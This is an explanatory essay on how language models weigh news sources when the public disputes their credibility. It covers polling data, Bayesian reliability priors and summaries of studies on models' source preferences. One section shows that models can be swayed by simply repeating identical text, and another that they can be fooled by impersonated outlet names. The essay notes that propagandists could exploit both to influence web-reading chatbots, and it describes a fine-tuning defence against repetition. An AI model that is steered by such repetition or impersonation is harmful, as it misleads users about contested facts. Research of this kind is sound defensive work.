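# Whose sources should a language model trust when the public disagrees about credibility?

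## What it means for a language model to trust a source

A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on language models, and some people now ask them questions they would once have taken to a newspaper or a search engine. The polling firm YouGov (2026) found in May that 10% of Americans, and 16% of those under 45, had got news from ChatGPT in the past month. Many of these questions have disputed answers. A model cannot observe events directly, so it relies on what its sources have written. A source is the outlet, body, government or person that a piece of information comes from. When sources contradict one another, the model's answer depends on which of them is given more weight.

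Saying that a model "trusts" a source describes how the model behaves. The model is more likely to include a claim in its answer, and to state it as plain fact, when the claim is attributed to that source.

Suppose a user asks a language model whether violent crime rose in their city last year. The police department's figures show a fall of 6%. A local newspaper reports that the department changed how it records assaults and that the real number rose. A popular podcaster says the department invented the figures.

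### Where trust enters an answer

Some of the weighting of sources happens in training. A model learns by predicting the next word across a large collection of documents, and it picks up the standing of sources from the way people write about them. Writers who mention a national statistics office usually go on to use its numbers, while writers who mention a supermarket tabloid often go on to make fun of it. Developers add their own judgement when they choose which pages to include and which to filter out as poor. In a later stage, people or other models score sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the high scores. If the scorers like answers that rely on police statistics, the model will tend to rely on them too. This can happen without anyone writing a list of approved outlets. Researchers can't simply read the model's source preferences out of it, so they infer them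 by changing the name on a claim and checking whether the answer changes. Training also stops at some date, so the model still reflects a source's old reputation if the source has since become better or worse.

Retrieval is the fetching of web pages or documents for a model to read before it answers. The model turns the question into one or more search queries. A search system finds matching pages and ranks them, and the software gives the model the top-ranked pages, often only as extracts. In the crime case, if the newspaper's story is behind a paywall and the podcaster publishes no transcript, the model might read only the police department's page and four local sites that repeat it. Weighing those five pages carefully will not reveal that anyone disputes how the department records assaults.

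The last stage is writing the answer. Suppose the newspaper's story did get through. The model now faces a knowledge conflict, meaning that two of its sources state incompatible facts. It can follow one and drop the other, or report both. It can also use attribution to signal how far to trust a claim. "Violent crime fell 6%" presents the number as fact, while "police say violent crime fell 6%" presents it as a claim by the police. The company that runs the chatbot can influence this stage with standing instructions about which kinds of source to prefer.

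These places are harder to separate in a working product than in theory. A reputation absorbed in training affects the search queries a model writes, since a model that associates crime figures with the police will search for police figures. The links under an answer therefore show which pages the model cited, but very little about why it had those pages to choose from.

### Reliability as a number

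A reliability prior is the probability a model assigns to a source being right before it evaluates the particular claim. People have them too. A small calculation shows how much these priors affect judgments about a claim.

Source A is right 90% of the time and source B 60% of the time. A says a claim is true, and B says it is false. Before hearing from either, a reader thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1. Assume that the sources are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other, and that each is equally reliable about true and false claims.

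A called the claim true, which A does 90% of the time when a claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false, so A's report multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.9/0.1, or 9. B called it false, which B does 40% of the time when a claim is true and 60% of the time when it is false, so B's report multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds.

1 × 9 × 2/3 = 6

Odds of 6 to 1 are a probability of 6/7, or about 86%. A second reader sees the same two reports but reverses the reliabilities, with A at 60% and B at 90%.

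1 × (0.6/0.4) × (0.1/0.9) = 1/6

That is a probability of 1/7, about 14%. Both readers saw the same reports, and neither made an error in reasoning. More reading can move them further apart. If they read a second pair of sources just like the first, again independent and in disagreement, their probabilities move to about 97% and 3%.

"Rational" here means only that each reader has combined the reports correctly. They cannot both be right about A and B. When events later settle a claim, as they do with election results or revised statistics, someone could in principle compare the track records and tell one of the readers to reconsider. But many contested claims are never settled by events, and the readers may not trust the same person to make the comparison.

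The calculation also distinguishes two attitudes that people call "distrust". A reader who thinks A is no better than a coin toss ignores A, multiplying the odds by 1, and ends at 40% based on B's word alone. A reader who thinks A is right only 30% of the time treats A's claim as evidence for the opposite, multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.7, and ends at about 22%.

Whether sources are independent matters as much as how reliable they are. Suppose three more outlets rewrite A's story without checking it. They add no evidence, so the first reader's odds should stay at 6 to 1. If that reader mistook them for independent sources, each as reliable as A, the reader would multiply the odds by 9 three more times and reach more than 4,000 to 1. The web has many rewritten stories, so when a model reads five pages that agree, all five may come from one report.

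A chatbot does not normally do this calculation when it answers, but the calculation is a useful standard of comparison. It also shows what is in dispute, because people who argue over a model's answer are often arguing over the figures of 90 and 60.

### How far Americans disagree

Democrats and Republicans hold nearly opposite views of some news outlets. Pew Research Center's *The Political Gap in Americans’ News Sources* (2025) asked 9,482 adults which of 30 outlets they had heard of, then which of those they trusted, then which of the rest they distrusted. Among Democrats, 58% trusted CNN and 14% distrusted it, while among Republicans, 21% trusted it and 58% distrusted it. Fox News was trusted by 56% of Republicans and distrusted by 64% of Democrats. (Pew counts independents with the party they lean towards.) According to the Associated Press (2025), Forbes and The Wall Street Journal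 were the only outlets of the 30 that more people trusted than distrusted in both parties.

A newer YouGov poll asked 2,102 citizens about 48 outlets. It measured net trust, the share who call an outlet trustworthy minus the share who call it untrustworthy. Ten outlets had positive net trust in both parties, including The Weather Channel and several business titles, such as Forbes, the Financial Times and the Economist. These outlets offer little common ground on questions about vaccines or voting, though some of the business titles do cover politics. CNN and Fox News each had an 85-point gap between the parties. YouGov points out that net trust roughly doubles such differences, so the gap in the share who simply trust each outlet is somewhat over 40 points, which is still very large.

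Trust can also change quickly. Democrats' net trust in CBS fell 32 points in a single year. Any weighting based on Democrats' trust would have had to lower CBS's weight sharply, whether or not CBS News had become less accurate.

Questions about whole institutions produce smaller gaps. *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) reports Gallup's September figures on the mass media. Pew Research Center asked about news organizations in the same month for *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen in the Past* (2026). The figures on scientists come from Pew's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (January 2026).

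| Share expressing trust or confidence in | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mass media | 33% | 50% | 22% | Fischer |
| Information from national news organizations | 62% | 73% | 50% | Pew Research Center |
| Information from local news organizations | 75% | 81% | 69% | Pew Research Center |
| Information from social media sites | 38% | 40% | 37% | Pew Research Center |
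| Scientists, to act in the public's best interests | 77% | 90% | 65% | Pew Research Center |

The top two rows put Americans' trust in the news at 33% and 62% in the same month, but the two pollsters asked different questions. Gallup asks about confidence in the media to report the news "fully, accurately and fairly" (*Americans' Trust in Media Remains at Trend Low*, 2024), which is a demanding standard for a whole industry. Pew asks about the information people get from national news organizations, and some respondents may think of the outlets they actually use. The gap is consistent with *Many Americans who generally distrust national news organizations still express trust in certain outlets* (Pew Research Center, 2025), which found that the same person often distrusts the news in general but trusts particular outlets. Anyone who wants a model to reflect "public trust" has to say which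 question they mean.

Both pollsters found that trust in the media rose over the year. Gallup had recorded a record low of 28% in 2025, and Saad (2026), in *U.S. Media Trust*, attributed the recovery mainly to Republicans, whose trust rose from 8% to 22%. The long-term trend is still downward. According to Fischer, 55% of Americans trusted the mass media in 1998 and 1999.

Many more people have confidence in scientists than in journalists, including majorities in both parties. But confidence in scientists, which stood at 87% in April 2020, fell 22 points among Republicans by the end of 2021 and has hardly changed since. The question also concerns scientists' motives, and a person might think that scientists mean well but are often wrong, or the reverse. Saad (2026), in *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*, reported that average confidence in institutions was below 30%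 for the fifth year running.

A model that predicted whether a user trusts a source from that user's vote alone would often be wrong, because trust varies within each party. In Pew's September survey, 57% of moderate and liberal Republicans trusted national news organizations, compared with 46% of conservative Republicans. Among Democrats, the share ranged from 65% of those under 30 to 86% of those 65 and over.

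Trust in news also varies by country, and the same chatbots serve many countries. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2025, an annual survey of online news audiences, 67% of Finns and 30% of Americans agreed that they could trust most news most of the time. A model that gave established newspapers a high weight would roughly match the attitude of most Finns but not that of most Americans.

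None of these surveys measures a reliability prior directly, since respondents were not asked how often CNN gets a claim right. A person can also distrust an outlet for what it leaves out while believing everything it reports. Still, gaps this wide make it likely that many Americans read the same pair of reports with very different priors.

### The two policies

Institutional trust is the policy of weighting sources by their standing with established journalism, science and government. A model that follows it gives more weight to a peer-reviewed article than to a blog post, and more to a newspaper that publishes corrections than to an anonymous account. The weights may vary by subject, since a health agency has standing on measles but not on tax law, and they may change when an institution's standing changes, but they are the same for every user. In the crime case, the model gives every user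 an answer based mainly on the police figures and the newspaper's reporting, with much less weight on the podcaster. In the worked example, if A has the better standing, the model tells every user that the claim is probably true.

User-relative trust is the policy of weighting sources as the person asking would weight them. The user may state those weights or choose them in a settings menu, or the model may guess them from the conversation. A user who trusts the podcaster and thinks the police are dishonest gets an answer that starts from the podcaster's account, while a neighbour with the opposite view gets one that starts from the police figures. In the worked example, the model tells one user 86% and the other 14%. The policy differs by definition from sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, because it takes only the weights from the user. If the podcaster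 had said that crime fell, the model would tell the first user that crime fell, even if that user didn't want to hear it.

A developer could combine the two, for instance by using one set of weights to choose pages and the user's own weights to decide which account comes first. But a developer cannot leave sources unweighted, because a search may match thousands of pages and the model will read only a few, so something has to rank them. Picking pages at random would favour whoever publishes the most. Giving both sides equal space is also a weighting. In the worked example, it amounts to treating A and B as equally reliable, which gives an answer of 50% that neither reader accepts. If the model answers from memory, without search or citations, the weighting depends on what it absorbed in training.

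A model can decline to answer a question because it is too contested, but it then needs a rule for which questions qualify, and that rule depends on whose disagreement counts. If a podcaster's objection is enough to make a city's police crime figures contested, the model is already giving the podcaster a good deal of weight; otherwise it is giving that weight to the police.

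## How models learn to prefer some sources, and how strongly

Information about where a passage came from can help a model predict the next words. If one site's pages are usually consistent with the rest of the training data, a model that learns their content will predict that other data better. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether ordinary training alone makes a model learn more from such a site than from others.

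### Experiments on training

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, built a small artificial test with two sources. They took Pythia, an openly available model with 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further, on a small dataset about famous people whose names they had replaced with meaningless aliases. The dataset contained definitions, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and separate questions and answers about what xyz did or where xyz lived. Each definition began with one of two tags, random strings of characters that stood for the two sources. Definitions with the reliable tag always fitted the answers elsewhere in the data, while those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, the data might define abc as Socrates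 and then say that abc lived in the UK.

The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, each carrying one of the two tags, without any questions. When they tested it on these aliases, it answered better about those whose definitions carried the reliable tag. The tags were random strings, so the model could only have learned the difference from the earlier batch, where one tag had helped it predict answers and the other had not.

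The effect was small. It first became noticeable in a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and was larger in bigger models. It disappeared when the tags gave no information about consistency. When a tag matched consistency 95% of the time, the model followed the tag even in the exceptions, learning false definitions from the usually reliable source more readily than true ones from the usually unreliable source. Any reliability prior carries this risk because it applies a source's general record to a particular claim. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had no settled explanation for the effect. They were also puzzled that, on one test, the model learned more from definitions with a tag it had never seen than from those with the reliable tag.

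Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge a model can store when most of its training text is useless. They trained models from scratch on invented biographies. One-eighth of the text described people who each appeared 100 times. The rest was junk: biographies of 100 million other people who appeared too rarely for the model to learn much about them. The junk cut the model's capacity for storing the useful biographies by a factor of up to 20. The researchers then put a special marker at the start of every useful biography, much as someone might write "wikipedia.org" before each Wikipedia paragraph. This reduced the loss to a factor of 2, even though nobody told the model that the marker meant anything.

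The junk in this experiment was no less accurate than the useful text, but its facts appeared less often. The model learned to favour text whose facts appeared repeatedly, so it might also have learned to favour a website that repeated one false story often enough.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) later used real web pages. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, they put the website's name before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters reached the same average test score as an ordinary one trained on 50% more text. On a test of everyday knowledge, the finished model got 60.9% right when the prompt began with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. Training with meaningless codes in place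 of the website names worked too, which led Gao and colleagues to conclude that the labels mainly serve to group documents from the same source.

Researchers have since disagreed about which labels help. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), web addresses sped up training, while quality scores and topic labels did not. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), quality scores and topic labels did help, provided they were fine-grained. Labels may also have a drawback, since experiments with artificial grammars in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that they made a model worse at working out from a short passage what sort of text it was reading. All this work is about training efficiency, so it gives only indirect evidence about which source a model will follow when two conflict.

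A more direct test found little effect of credibility. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on thousands of synthetic documents that asserted something false, for instance that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F. They rewrote the documents so that the claims came from well-known and credible people and institutions, from invented ones, or from nobody in particular. The models adopted the false claims about equally in each case. Consistency among the documents and direct statement of the claim mattered much more. Replacing technical language with plainer language made the training less effective on some tests, though the rewriting also changed other things.

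These documents resemble real text far more than random tags do, so the result is evidence against a strong version of the idea that models learn more from credible sources. It doesn't refute the idea, because the documents all supported the same false fact, and none set a trusted source against a conflicting account. The clearest evidence that models learn from training which sources are reliable still comes from artificial data, and nobody has measured how much this learning contributes to source preferences in a full-sized commercial model.

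### Filtering and post-training

Developers also choose which pages a model is trained on. Gao and colleagues ran their main experiments on DCLM-Baseline, a public training set of pages that a classifier scored as high quality in a larger web collection. The classifier is a small program that scores a page by its wording and cannot check its accuracy. If the filter removes a site's pages, the training data may still include what other people wrote about the site. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment suggests why developers filter anyway, since a model learns fewer useful facts when its training data includes junk.

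Post-training, the later stage of training, also affects which sources a model prefers. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) compared two models derived from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Meta had trained one to follow instructions, and DeepSeek had trained the other on the written reasoning of its own R1 model. The two had markedly different source preferences, although they had first learned from the same web text. Itay Itzhak and colleagues had earlier concluded that most cognitive biases in models take shape before post-training, but they studied general errors of reasoning and did not look at sources. A comparison of two models can't settle how much each stage contributes, but it does show that a developer can change a model's source preferences without changing the original training data.

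### Government, then newspapers, then individuals

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured source preferences with facts and sources that no model could have seen in training. They took 373 fictional entities, including people, places and organisations, from an existing dataset and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters. This gave them 7,440 pairs of contradictory tables, with both versions about equally plausible. They also invented the sources: government agencies such as a civil registry, newspapers such as the Melvidra News Press, private individuals such as Matthew Chen, and social media accounts such as @GrantedMortal7505.

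Thirteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, then had to choose between the two versions, A and B. Each model answered once without any sources and once with a source named for each table. The source preference for a pair is the change in the model's answer:

source preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

P(A) is the probability that the model assigns to answer A, scaled so that the probabilities of A and B add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives A 55% without sources, and 75% when a government agency backs A and a social media user backs B. Its preference for the agency over the user is 20 percentage points on that pair. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any leaning the model already had towards A. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, because models tend to favour an option for its position, and averaged the result over all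 pairs.

All 13 models preferred claims with a source to claims without one. When both claims had sources, 11 of the 13 ranked government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. The researchers combined the 13 rankings using the single transferable vote, an election method in which voters rank the candidates. The combined ranking put government first and newspapers second, with private individuals and social media users last. Every model's preferences were also consistent, so a model that put government above newspapers and newspapers above individuals also put government above individuals.

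Within each type of source, all the models leaned towards newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender made little difference. The newspapers were invented, so a name that sounded like a newspaper was enough to gain an advantage over a named person. This would also help partisan sites that present themselves as local news.

This order resembles institutional trust, although nobody gave the models a policy. Gallup finds that Americans have low confidence in institutions, so many users would not choose this order. Schuster and colleagues don't recommend it as a rule. They think trust in institutions is generally good, but they point out that special interests can capture an institution, and that people on the margins of society are sometimes more credible than the official account.

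Because the first test made the models pick a side, the researchers repeated it with a third option, "Can't be answered". This was arguably the right reply, since nothing in the tables showed which version was true. Most models still put most of their probability on A or B, and 11 of the 13 ranked the sources in the same order as before. With sources shown, abstention rates were 1.3% or less for the three OLMo-2 models but 55.9% for Qwen2.5-14B.

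The models' stated preferences often differed from those they showed in their choices. Schuster and colleagues also asked each model directly which of two sources was more credible, for 15 kinds of contrast. In 139 of the 195 cases, the model stated the same preference it had shown in its choices, but significantly more strongly. In 38 others, it stated the opposite preference.

### The effect of repetition

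Repetition could overturn this order. Schuster and colleagues set one government agency, the type of source the models favoured most, against social media users, the type they favoured least, and gave the users' version extra support in three ways:

- Two different users each had their own copy of the same table. The models switched to the users' version, and the average preference moved by 34 points.
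- One table named both users as its sources. The models stayed with the government, and the average moved by only 6 points.
- One user's table appeared twice, with the same name on it both times. The models switched again, and the average moved by 30 points.

The models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it. Two users who agree are at least weak evidence for what they say, but the models hardly reacted to a second user unless the text appeared a second time. They reacted almost as strongly when the second copy came from the same user as when it came from a different one. The reader in the previous section's calculation mistakenly treated rewritten copies of one story as independent reports. The models made a worse mistake, because the copies were openly from one account.

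This weakness gives propagandists an easy way to influence chatbots that read the web, because someone who cannot acquire a good reputation can still publish the same text many times. Telling a model to assess the credibility of its sources, and that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice", reduced the effect of repetition, but usually not by enough to restore the original ranking of sources.

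Fine-tuning did better. Schuster and colleagues took two copies of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and left one unchanged as a teacher. They trained the other, the student, on conflicts in which one of the tables appeared twice, pushing its answer probabilities towards those the teacher gave for the same conflict without the repetition. This goal had 80% of the weight in training, and keeping the student close to the teacher on ordinary conflicts had the other 20%. The researchers trained the student on newspapers and private individuals, then tested it on government agencies and social media users to see whether the training carried over to new types of source. They also prompted the student to consider credibility.

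| Conflict tested on Gemma-3-4B | Effect of repetition, before | After | Preference for government, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 points | 9.55 points | 29.6 points | 21.5 points |
| Government against social media user | 33.2 points | 7.2 points | 3.4 points | 9.1 points |

The effect of repetition fell by 79.2% against unattributed claims and by 78.3% against social media users. In the case where the original preferences were harder to preserve, the student kept 72.5% of the teacher's preference for government. In the bottom row, Gemma-3-4B favoured government over social media users by only 3.4 points before the fix, and one repeated table had about ten times that effect. The models ranked sources in a similar order, but the gaps between sources were not all large.

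The fix makes a model keep its existing source preferences, whether or not they are good. The repeated tables were also identical, whereas websites usually reword what they copy. Schuster and colleagues do not know whether the fix would work on realistic documents.

### The same story under different names

Khan and colleagues tested 12 models from six providers on real news outlets, academic journals and online shops. In the news test, a model received two stories that said the same thing in different words, each labelled with a different outlet, and had to pick the one with higher journalistic standards. The researchers balanced the order of the stories. A model that judged by content alone should have picked each outlet about half the time. Each outlet's score was the share of its pairings that it won.

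Larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the same outlets highest. News outlets produced bigger differences than journals or shops did. The preferences also depended on the subject. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of its pairings when the paper was about health and in 19% when it was about computer vision. The models seem to use reputation as a judgement about expertise in a subject, which is closer to how a careful reader uses it than a single score for each source would be.

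The models were worse at recognising a source under another name. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of its pairings when it saw the full name, but in only 53%, barely above chance, when it saw the handle @apfactcheck. Most outlets kept roughly the same rank under different names, but Khan and colleagues warn that an impersonator could exploit the differences. Some models also responded differently when a source's age was given as "established in" a certain year rather than as a number of years.

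Identical stories are rare outside a laboratory, so the researchers also used AllSides, a website that collects articles from the left, centre and right about the same event. For each of 3,855 events, a model had to choose one of three articles and explain its choice. The researchers hid the outlets' names in one version, showed them in another, and swapped them in three more, so that a right-leaning outlet's article might carry a left-leaning outlet's name.

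Showing the outlets' names substantially changed which articles the models chose, and swapping the names changed the choices again. The models still chose articles from right-leaning outlets when those articles carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, in line with the preferences the researchers had measured on identical stories. Smaller models from the same companies chose more evenly.

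The conference abstract of *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* attributes the left-leaning skew that earlier researchers had found in models' news recommendations to trust in certain sources "rather than the content itself". The main text more cautiously describes source preferences as increasing a skew against right-leaning articles, so the articles' content may also have contributed. Nobody scored the articles for accuracy, so the experiment cannot show whether the favoured outlets deserved their advantage.

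Khan and colleagues then added an instruction not to favour any particular source. The instruction had little effect, and in some cases the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles grew. Instructions worked much better in a separate test where models chose between sellers on Amazon. GPT-4.1-Nano picked the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when the prompt told it to prioritise price. Models may find it easier to follow a stated criterion than to ignore a learned association. If so, a user who names the sources they trust might have more success than one who asks for neutrality, although the Amazon test did not involve news.

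Liao and Cao (2026) had more success with a similar instruction in *Brand-as-Memory*, which tested models that read images. They made screenshots of news articles and changed only the newspaper's name at the top, using eight British and American outlets. In their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the outlet had about 1.8 times as much influence on the credibility judgement as the quality of the article's sourcing. A one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet cut the outlet's effect by 89%.

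However, the researchers asked the model "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?", which a person would reasonably answer from the newspaper's name. When they asked instead whether the article cited specific sources, records or figures, the model's answers depended on the article and hardly at all on the name. So the 1.8 figure is weak evidence that models neglect an article's content. The instruction to judge by the evidence may also have worked so well because it clarified which question the researchers meant.

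Khan and colleagues also looked for the origin of the preferences in training text by counting how often each outlet's name appeared in the same document as the phrase "journalistic standards". They searched ten large collections of text that developers use for training. The counts did not explain the rankings. Fox News had a high count and a low rank, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high ranks. This rules out the simple explanation that models favour whichever name appears most often alongside the phrase. But "Fox News has high journalistic standards" and "Fox News has no journalistic standards" both add to the same count, so the models may still have learned from what writers say about each outlet.

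### Judgements of named authors

Attributing a statement to a person can also change how a model judges it. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 disputed topics, such as vaccination, the war in Ukraine and the status of Taiwan. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and one from the French company Mistral. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings in total. The prompt named no author in one condition, and in the others it attributed the statement to a person, to a person from China, France or the United States, or to an AI model.

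When no author was named, the four models' agreement with statements written by themselves and one another averaged more than 90%. Agreement fell in all four when the author was given as "a person from China". It fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by about 6 points across all topics and 24 points in international politics. In international politics, agreement fell by 14 points in Grok 2 and about 3 in o3-mini, while Mistral's fall was not statistically significant. Attributing the statements to an AI model changed average agreement by less than one point.

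Some individual results were more extreme. DeepSeek Reasoner scored a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when its author was "a person" and 0% when its author was "a person from China". Its written explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2's score for a statement supporting public healthcare dropped from 95% to 0% when the author was described as being from the United States. Germani and Spitale think the scores reflected whether a statement matched the views the models associated with the author's country. They also suggest that post-training might have rewarded models for repeating official positions on sensitive subjects.

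If their explanation is right, the drop has little to do with reliability. A model that considered Chinese authors less reliable should agree less with their statements in general, but these ratings fell most when a statement departed from the author's supposed national view. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement even rose slightly when the author was Chinese. A human reader might well give extra weight to someone who contradicts their own government. The statements were also mostly opinions, so the experiment is weaker evidence than the work of Schuster and colleagues about how models handle conflicting facts.

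### Whether the preferences follow accuracy

A model could have strong source preferences and still rank the wrong sources highest. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested this with 132 real news sites, 13 models and about 670,000 trials. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as the share of Americans who thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told it that a particular news site had given a figure, which was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three, and asked again. A model that uses sources well should move its answer further for a reliable site than for an unreliable one. The researchers measured reliability with a score that combines several professional ratings.

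The models changed their answers only slightly more for reliable sites than for unreliable ones. The correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the change was 0.03, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For a site's popularity, it was 0.07. When the researchers compared two sites on the same question and claim, the more reliable one moved the answer further only 51% or 52% of the time. Results were similar when they presented the claim as something the model had found on the web, which they tried with two models.

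Lack of knowledge was only part of the problem. When the researchers asked the models to rate each site before answering again, the ratings correlated moderately (0.41) with the professional scores. The models then gave reliability more weight than before, though still not much. Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend that developers add such an instruction to chatbots that search the web.

These results seem to conflict with the strong preferences that Schuster and colleagues and Khan and colleagues found, but the tasks were different. Those researchers made a model choose between two nearly equal options, so the source's name was one of the few things that could affect the choice. Ashkinaze and colleagues gave a model a single claim to weigh against its own earlier answer, and the name had little effect. They also compared news sites with one another, which differ less than a government agency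 and an anonymous account do. The studies agree about popularity, since the models in *Whose Facts Win?* also favoured sources with larger audiences. A model that treats popularity as a sign of accuracy will do reasonably well when the popular outlets are careful, but badly when a popular outlet is often wrong.

Models can also misjudge how much to trust a source when they are told how reliable it is. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), researchers gave a Gemma model and a Qwen model multiple-choice questions with a hint from a predictor, and told them how often the predictor was right. With four options, a predictor that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, and one that is right 0% of the time rules out the answer it gives. Both models moved substantially towards the hinted answer in both cases, and they moved further for a predictor described as 1% reliable than for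 one described as 5% reliable. A developer who wanted models like these to follow user-relative trust could not rely on them to weight sources correctly just by giving them the user's reliability figures.

### The models tested

Most of this evidence comes from small or older models.

| Experiment | Models | Size in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families | 3 to 72 billion |
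| Khan and colleagues | 10 open-weight models, GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-4.1-Nano | 1 to 14 billion for the open-weight models |
| Liao and Cao | 7 open-weight models that read images | 2 to 14 billion |
| Germani and Spitale | o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral | Not reported |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | From 7 billion; undisclosed for most |

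The newest commercial model in the table is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and the companies have since replaced it and its rivals. Khan and colleagues and Liao and Cao found stronger source preferences in larger models, which suggests that the most capable current models might have even stronger ones. But Ashkinaze and colleagues found that larger and newer models were no better at giving more weight to reliable sites. GPT-5's correlation with reliability was 0.03, the same as the average.

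GPT-5 was much better at judging the claims themselves. When its first answer was right and a news site contradicted it, GPT-5 kept its answer 92% of the time, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model. Better models may therefore rely less on a source's reputation when they already know the answer. That would help little with yesterday's news or a disputed local statistic, where a model has no knowledge to check the claim against.

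Current chatbots also work differently from the systems tested in these experiments. Many reason at length before they answer, and they can run several searches and trace a claim to its origin. Schuster and colleagues allowed no step-by-step reasoning, and Ashkinaze and colleagues did not test a complete search system. More reasoning could help a model notice that five pages all copy one report, or it could give the model more chances to rely on a familiar name. The experiments do not show which is more common in current products.

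Testing a new model would not be difficult. Khan and colleagues have published their data and code. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a summary of Germani and Spitale's work, suggests a check that any user can do by requesting the same evaluation twice, once with the source named and once without.

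## How models rate news outlets, compared with experts and the public

Researchers can also ask a model directly how credible an outlet is. Schuster and colleagues found that models' stated preferences often differ from their choices, so these ratings are an imperfect guide to what a model will do when two sources conflict. But researchers can collect ratings for thousands of outlets and compare them with expert ratings, which are reliability scores that professional reviewers assign using published criteria.

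### Ratings from a web address

*Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) contains the largest set of such ratings. Its latest version covers nine models that OpenAI, Google and Meta released in 2024. The researchers gave each model only the web addresses of 7,523 news sites, one at a time, and asked for a credibility score from 0 to 1, or −1 if the model had no knowledge of the site. All nine models rated Reuters above 0.9.

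Larger models declined to rate sites more often than smaller ones from the same company, and all the models declined more often when a site was less popular. Only 3,077 sites, or 41%, received a score from every model. When Yang and Menczer checked the answers for 200 sites by hand, they found that smaller models made more mistakes. Some models scored a site they had failed to identify, and some described the wrong organisation. Five of the nine mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. A developer can see from a refusal that the model lacks information, but the score for a misidentified site looks like any other score.

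Yang and Menczer compared the models' scores with a composite of six sets of expert ratings from *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023). The average correlation between a model's ranking of the sites and the experts' was 0.50. The models agreed much more with one another, at 0.79. Yang and Menczer suggest that the models had learned from much of the same text about news outlets. If so, agreement among the nine models is much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent raters. The older GPT-3.5 also reached 0.50, so newer models were not clearly closer to the experts.

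### Giving the model a party

For 2,683 of the sites, Yang and Menczer knew whether Democrats or Republicans shared them more on Twitter. They asked the models to rate these sites again after adding a sentence to the prompt, such as "You identify as a Republican on the US political spectrum." They measured each model's political lean by subtracting the expert score from the model's score:

rating bias = model's score − expert score

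A model favours the left compared with the experts if it gives left-leaning sites a higher average result than right-leaning ones. With no assigned identity, seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning sites, all except GPT-4 and o1-mini. All nine favoured right-leaning sites when given a Republican identity, and eight favoured left-leaning sites when given a Democratic one. An Independent identity removed the lean in five models and left a milder one in the other four. It also brought the ratings closer to the experts' than they were with no identity.

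A single sentence assigning a model a party was therefore enough to change how it rated thousands of outlets. A chatbot that guessed its user's party and adopted it would probably shift its ratings in the same way, which is a crude form of user-relative trust. In most cases, the average of the Democratic and Republican ratings matched the experts' ratings better than either set did alone.

The formula accounts for the higher expert scores of left-leaning sites in this sample. A model that copied the experts exactly would show no bias, so the lean that Yang and Menczer found is in addition to any lean in the expert ratings. But the formula also assumes that models and experts use the scale in the same way. Suppose experts give a left-leaning site 0.7 and a right-leaning one 0.4, while a model that spreads its scores more widely gives them 0.8 and 0.3. Both rank the sites in the same order,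 but the formula gives a bias of +0.1 for the left-leaning site and −0.1 for the right-leaning one. Some of the measured lean could come from this difference in spread.

### What the models base their verdicts on

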